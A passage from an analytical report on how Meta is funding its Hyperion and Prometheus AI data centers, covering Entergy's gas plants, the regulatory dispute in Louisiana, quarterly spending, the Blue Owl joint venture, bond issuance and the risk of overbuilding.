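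Entergy argues that Meta's payments will exceed the annual cost of the new equipment, and that the plants can serve all its customers and sell into regional markets. Having other buyers makes the plants less likely to stand idle after Meta leaves, but doesn't guarantee enough demand for 7.5 GW. The outcome depends on contract terms that outsiders can't fully check.

IEEFA, a research group that favors a move away from fossil fuels, describes another cost that could arrive much sooner in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026). It expects the plants to make the region more dependent on gas and raise electricity bills when gas prices rise. Customers would face those higher bills even if Meta paid for every turbine.

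Construction costs are also uncertain. Hawkins (2026) reported in November, in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, that one of the approved plants was already over its original budget. In March, Blum put the cost of all ten plants at nearly $11 billion, less than S&P Global's later figure for seven, but the two estimates may not cover the same equipment.

Opponents have had trouble getting Meta's figures. In July an administrative law judge ordered the company to hand over documents on its investment, the permanent jobs it expected to create and the electricity it would need. Meta appealed to the commission, which overturned the order by three votes to one at its August meeting, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026). The Louisiana Public Service Commission's transcript (2026) records a complaint by Davante Lewis, the commissioner who has opposed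 the project throughout, that his colleagues bent the rules whenever it suited Entergy and Meta. The day before the meeting, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that an Entergy executive had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions.

*As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (Arbaje, 2026) reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, have taken the dispute over the documents to a state court. The article first appeared on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, so it presents one side's case. But the documents would help in judging the 5 GW target, because Entergy has described the new demand as more than 1 GW, which is too broad to show how large the campus will be.

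In Richland Parish, the clearest gains so far come from construction. Meta has awarded more than $1.6 billion in contracts to Louisiana companies, and higher sales tax revenue has paid for record salary supplements for teachers and school staff. The head of the local chamber of commerce says more people are moving in and young people have more reason to stay. But Goldman notes that the project has grown so quickly that residents may struggle to notice changes in time to object. Many of the jobs are also temporary. The state expects 7,500 construction workers at the peak but only about 1,000 permanent jobs at the finished campus, or one for every $50 million Meta has committed.

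## How Meta is paying for the clusters

Meta is on course to spend between $177 billion and $187 billion on capital projects from July 2025 to the end of 2026. That is slightly less than $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions", but Meta will probably pass that amount early in 2027. Up to September 2026, Meta's business brought in more cash in total than the projects cost. Spending exceeded incoming cash only in the last quarter of that period, though Meta had started borrowing heavily a year earlier.

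### Adding up the spending

All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Long-term debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 28.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 58.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 58.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 83.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 83.7 |
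| Total | 163.1 | 127.3 | 35.8 | |

The first four rows come from Meta's quarterly results, starting with those published in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). For the last row, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives capital expenditure and free cash flow, which together imply cash from operations.

Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter. Even the lower figure is 41% more than it spent in the third quarter, which was a record. Investors had expected it to spend $41 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta has recently been spending more slowly than expected, so the low end of the range looks more likely than the high end. But Meta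 raised the low end on 21 October, three weeks into the fourth quarter, when it probably knew most of what it had on order.

If fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, the total since July 2025 would be $162 billion. Meta would then reach $200 billion a few months later, still much sooner than the three years implied by its mid-2025 spending rate.

In October 2025, Meta said only that its spending would increase by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025. Spending rose by $33 billion in 2025, so this implied more than $105 billion in 2026. Meta (2026) gave its first range in January 2026, $115 billion to $135 billion. It raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion in April, then raised the low end twice.

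Meta (2026) attributed the April increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data center costs for future years. Susan Li, the finance chief, also said on the earnings call that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Both reasons can be true, but some of the extra $10 billion bought the same equipment at a higher price, not more compute.

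Meta hasn't said how much it will spend in 2027. In April, Zuckerberg and Li gave investors reason to expect another increase, Bleeker (2026) reports in *Meta's CFO Says "Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More Central"*. In October, Meta was still working on its budget and promised more specific guidance with its fourth-quarter results, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*. An S&P Global analyst quoted by Gerut expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's share stayed the same, it would spend over $200 billion in 2027, though this is only a rough estimate.

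### What the total includes

The total covers everything Meta builds, including servers used to choose posts and advertisements. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that "a substantial amount" of its compute goes to training models. The rest goes to products and the existing business. Meta doesn't publish the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money has gone to superintelligence.

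Meta is also paying for other gigawatt-scale sites, in El Paso, Texas, and in Iowa, Indiana and Alberta.

Capital expenditure leaves out some of what Meta spends on compute. Meta has signed several deals to rent capacity from cloud companies in 2026 and 2027, and the rent counts as an operating expense. Capital expenditure also excludes most of the construction at Hyperion, because a joint venture has been paying for it since October 2025. Including both could bring the total to $200 billion by the end of 2026, but some of that money would come from Meta's partners.

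### What the two clusters cost

Meta's announced price for the Hyperion campus rose from $10 billion in December 2024 to $27 billion in October 2025 and more than $50 billion in July 2026. Part of the increase is because the planned floor area grew about two and a half times, but the cost per square foot also roughly doubled.

Epoch AI's estimates are much higher because they include the chips. Epoch puts Prometheus at $38.7 billion for 1.02 GW of IT power and Hyperion at $78.2 billion for 2.06 GW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 GW would cost $190 billion, nearly four times the announced $50 billion.

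The announced price probably leaves out the chips and servers. Meta said the $27 billion was for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The $27 billion is about 35% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2.06 GW. The same share of $190 billion would be about $66 billion, which is consistent with the announced "more than $50 billion". The announced price may also leave out interest and Entergy's power plants, which Meta will pay for through its electricity contracts. Neither the announced price nor Epoch AI's estimate covers replacing the chips, which Meta will have to do long before the buildings wear out.

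With Hyperion at 5 GW and Prometheus at 1 GW, the two clusters would cost nearly $230 billion. Zuckerberg's estimate of "hundreds of billions" is therefore realistic for the plans he described, even without counting Meta's other sites.

The two clusters account for only a minority of Meta's capital spending so far. Prometheus should have about 676 MW of IT power at the end of 2026, which would cost about $26 billion at Epoch AI's cost per megawatt. That is around 14% of Meta's capital expenditure since July 2025. The share is uncertain because landlords own some of the halls and Meta may have bought chips in advance, but most of the money must have gone elsewhere. Hyperion has no working computers yet, so most of the spending on its chips is still to come.

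### The Hyperion joint venture

Meta brought in the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to help pay for Hyperion's first phase. It set out the terms in an announcement on 21 October 2025:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a new company. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of it, and Meta owns 20%.
2. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion. Meta's accounts for that quarter show a matching receipt of $2.55 billion as "Proceeds from Venture distribution", without naming the venture.
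3. The owners agreed to cover the $27 billion construction cost in proportion to their stakes. Blue Owl's side borrowed much of its share by selling bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors.
4. Meta manages the construction. When the buildings are finished, it will rent the whole campus for four years, with options to extend.
5. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the value of the campus, up to a cap.

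The last step is a residual value guarantee, which protects the lenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta guarantees a value of $20 billion and then moves out. Meta would pay the $6 billion difference if the campus were then worth $14 billion, and nothing if it were worth $22 billion.

Three accounting rules keep most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet. First, under US rules, a company has to include a venture's debts with its own if it controls the activities that matter most to the venture's finances and bears a large part of the gains or losses. Meta says it doesn't have that control. Second, a tenant has to record rent only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay, and only once the lease begins. For a four-year lease, that can mean four years of rent, even if the tenant expects to renew. Third, Meta has to record the guarantee only to the extent that it will probably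 have to pay, so a large maximum payment can appear as zero.

Critics see this as hidden debt. Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked about these "off-balance sheet obligations" on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026). Li replied that the partnerships let Meta review its needs every four years and that the value of the backstop falls over time.

That is a fair description of the contract, but Meta still carries much of the risk that a borrower would. Hyperion is meant to be one of its main training sites for many years, and Meta has just committed to more than doubling the site's size. If Meta stays, it will pay rent for much longer than four years, and that rent will repay the bonds. If it leaves, the guarantee may cost it money. The cap and the exit dates make Meta's risk smaller than it would be on an ordinary loan.

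The amount is manageable for a company of Meta's size. Counting the full $27 billion as Meta's debt overstates what it owes, but even then the total would be about $139 billion, including the $83.7 billion of ordinary debt and $28.7 billion of lease obligations that Meta reported in June. Meta's operations brought in $133 billion in the year to September 2026. The hidden debt would become more worrying if Meta financed many more sites the same way.

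On 28 July 2026 Meta announced a second venture, a partnership with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to develop a 1 GW data center in El Paso. Li presented it as an example of how Meta can use outside capital "to supplement the cash flow generated by our business".

### Bonds and non-voting shares

Most of the new borrowing is on Meta's own balance sheet. The company raised $29.9 billion from long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Its long-term debt has almost tripled in a year. Meta has also stopped buying back shares. It bought none in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than $10 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

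Meta still holds about two-thirds of the money it borrowed. Between September 2025 and September 2026, its debt rose by $55 billion, while its cash and marketable securities rose by $38 billion, to $82.4 billion. Meta went from having $15.6 billion more in cash and securities than in debt to having $1.3 billion less. Li says Meta borrows because long-term debt suits long-lived assets and lowers its cost of capital. The accounts are consistent with that, but also with Meta building a reserve before a more expensive year.

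In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of shares without voting rights. Shareholders will receive one new share for each share they own, and trading should start in late January 2027. The distribution raises no money by itself, since it works like a share split. Meta could later sell more of the new shares to investors, or use them to pay employees or buy companies, without reducing Zuckerberg's control. AlphaSense reports that Meta has announced no specific financing plans.

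Zuckerberg also has a personal reason to want the shares. Meta warned in a securities filing, quoted by The Straits Times, that his voting power "could drop to approximately 53 percent or lower" if he had to sell stock to pay higher taxes. A tax on billionaires was on California's ballot in November. With the new shares, he could sell stock to pay such a tax and keep his voting power.

### Can the business still cover it?

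Zuckerberg's claim that Meta had the capital from its business was true when he made it and has largely remained true. From July 2025 to September 2026, Meta's operations brought in $163 billion and its capital expenditure was $127 billion. The remaining $36 billion would also have covered the $27 billion for Hyperion's buildings.

Zuckerberg's stronger claim, that Meta's cash flow would fund everything, stopped being accurate in October 2025, when Meta brought in Blue Owl and began selling bonds. Meta still had $14.1 billion of free cash flow that quarter, so it was choosing to use outside money. It had less choice by mid-2026, when free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter and Meta still had to pay $1.4 billion in dividends and $4.3 billion in taxes on employees' share awards.

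Free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Higher capital expenditure caused the whole drop, since cash from operations rose by almost $3 billion. The fourth quarter could be worse, because cash from operations would have to be 50% higher than in the third quarter to cover $49 billion of capital expenditure. The end of the year is Meta's best season for advertising, but the company expects revenue to rise by only 13 to 18% from the third quarter.

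Legal penalties are adding to the strain on Meta's finances. In August, Meta agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over ten years to settle claims about harm to young users. The sum depends partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Meta took a $9.9 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter, and its operating income fell to $13.0 billion from $20.5 billion a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). On 21 October, a judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay another $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal, but if it loses, the payment would use about 30% of its cash and securities.

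Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading following the October results, but shares tied to AI fell sharply in early November. Reuters wrote in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. In a long slump, Meta would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money.

### Is Meta building too much?

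Meta could overbuild because it has to order buildings and power years before it knows how much people will use its AI products. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, is confident about finding good uses for the capacity Meta is adding in 2026 and 2027, but said visibility "declines as you get to '28 and beyond". Hyperion's first gigawatt is due at the end of 2028.

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg argued for building early so that Meta would be ready if superintelligence arrived soon. If it took longer, he said, the advertising and recommendation business could use the extra compute. In the worst case, Meta would slow new construction while it grew into what it had already built.

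So far there is no sign of idle capacity: Meta is short of compute, rents more from cloud companies and keeps raising its estimates of what it needs. But using the compute doesn't show that it earns back its cost. Advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reported, and Meta credits AI with part of that growth. Profits are growing more slowly than sales, however, and even without the legal charge, operating income would have risen only 11%.

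Meta could also sell spare compute. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He would rather Meta use most of it, because he expects higher margins from selling AI services than from renting out chips. The offers are good evidence that Meta hasn't overbuilt yet, but weaker evidence about 2029, because the high prices come from a shortage that Meta and its rivals are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end. If they all build too much, Meta will be trying to rent out chips at the same time as its rivals.

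Leaving Hyperion would have the same problem. Meta would be most likely to want to leave during a glut, when the campus would be worth less and the guarantee would cost more.

Slowing down would work better, provided Meta does it before buying the servers. Li said that for 2028 and later, Meta is laying "data center and network foundations" and waiting to decide on servers until it knows more about demand. Subtracting the $27 billion for buildings and infrastructure from Epoch AI's estimate for the first 2 GW at Hyperion leaves about $51 billion, most of which Meta could delay or avoid spending.
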